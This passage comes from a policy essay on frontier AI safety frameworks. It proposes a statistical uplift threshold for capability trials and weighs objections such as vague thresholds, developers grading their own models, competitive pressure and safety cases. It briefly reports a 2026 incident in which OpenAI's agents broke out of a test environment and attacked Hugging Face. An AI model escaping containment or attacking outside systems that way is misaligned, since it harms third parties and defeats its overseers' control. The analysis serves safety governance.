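A better rule would require developers to rule out a specified uplift. The threshold might be a success rate 10 percentage points higher than with the best open model, for a stated skill, budget and time. The developer would treat it as crossed unless the whole 95% confidence interval lay below 10 points. If 10 out of 100 people succeeded in each group, the interval would extend to about 8 points and the model would pass. If two out of 20 succeeded in each, it would extend to about 19 points and the model would fail, even though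 the observed uplift was zero in both trials. This would give developers a reason to run larger trials. The 10-point threshold is still a judgement. It would identify only models that make a large difference, and is far too high to exclude the one-in-a-thousand effect.

Placing the burden of proof this way has a precedent. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. About three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards.

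A developer's response to crossing the threshold should depend on the trial's results. If the deployed model gives a large uplift over open ones, the developer could delay its general release, offer the strongest engineering help only to verified customers, or limit bulk collection of answers in sensitive fields. Testing each step separately would help it choose. If most of the uplift came from training data, for instance, restricting help with debugging would inconvenience many people for very little benefit. If only the helpful-only version gives a large uplift, as in case A, the developer mainly needs to stop people from bypassing the safeguards or stealing the weights. In either case, an outside evaluator should check the result.

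The restrictions should have a review date. Once an open model gives the same help, the restrictions achieve little but still burden legitimate users. Under its own framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI publicly acknowledges doing so, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than that developer.

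### The case against a threshold

Companies have found it hard to define thresholds for AI research even when they can observe the work every day. Anthropic revised its definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A threshold for help to outsiders would be even harder to define, because most outsiders will never tell the company what they built.

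Experts may also disagree about whether a model has crossed an existing threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that if the incident did not reach OpenAI's Critical level, the company needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another commentator thought the definition of Critical might require a more serious type of software flaw. Stating P, B, T, X and Y in advance would avoid some of these arguments, but developers could still argue about whether the chosen values were right.

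A further objection is that developers assess their own models. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks, but none tested it for AI self-improvement. It calls for independent bodies to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, also criticises that company's reliance on internal judgement. A developer that designed its own test of how much a model helps outsiders could choose an impossible project and report that nobody had succeeded.

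Companies may also abandon the response when it becomes expensive. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It rewrote that policy in February 2026 and now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety argument, but only in limited circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

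Competition is a particularly strong objection because the behaviour that would cross the threshold is also what customers pay for. A company that withheld good engineering help would lose business to rivals that offered it, and someone building a copy could switch to those rivals too. A shared rule would reduce this problem. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for common standards that would require developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing successive levels of capability. OpenAI favours basing those levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Measuring perplexity would cost much less than a trial with 400 people, but it would not show how much a model helps a beginner or whether an open model would have helped just as much.

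Developers could avoid a fixed threshold by including the trial in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says such documentation should ideally come before any further large-scale reinforcement learning, though it describes full safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to release. With a safety case, a reviewer could weigh a small uplift in a very capable model differently from the same uplift in a weak one. But a company could also bend a flexible argument more easily than a fixed threshold when a release is late, and outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the company had kept its word.

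OpenAI formally tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Unauthorised proliferation seems plausible and new, and it could be severe if the copy were capable enough. It is also hard to remedy, since nobody can recall a finished copy. The only criterion it clearly fails is measurability, because nobody has yet run a suitable trial. OpenAI has "research categories" for dangers that need this kind of work before it can set a reliable threshold. Until somebody does that work, a provisional threshold that triggers an outside trial is easier to defend than one that stops a release, because a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary trial rather than block a product.
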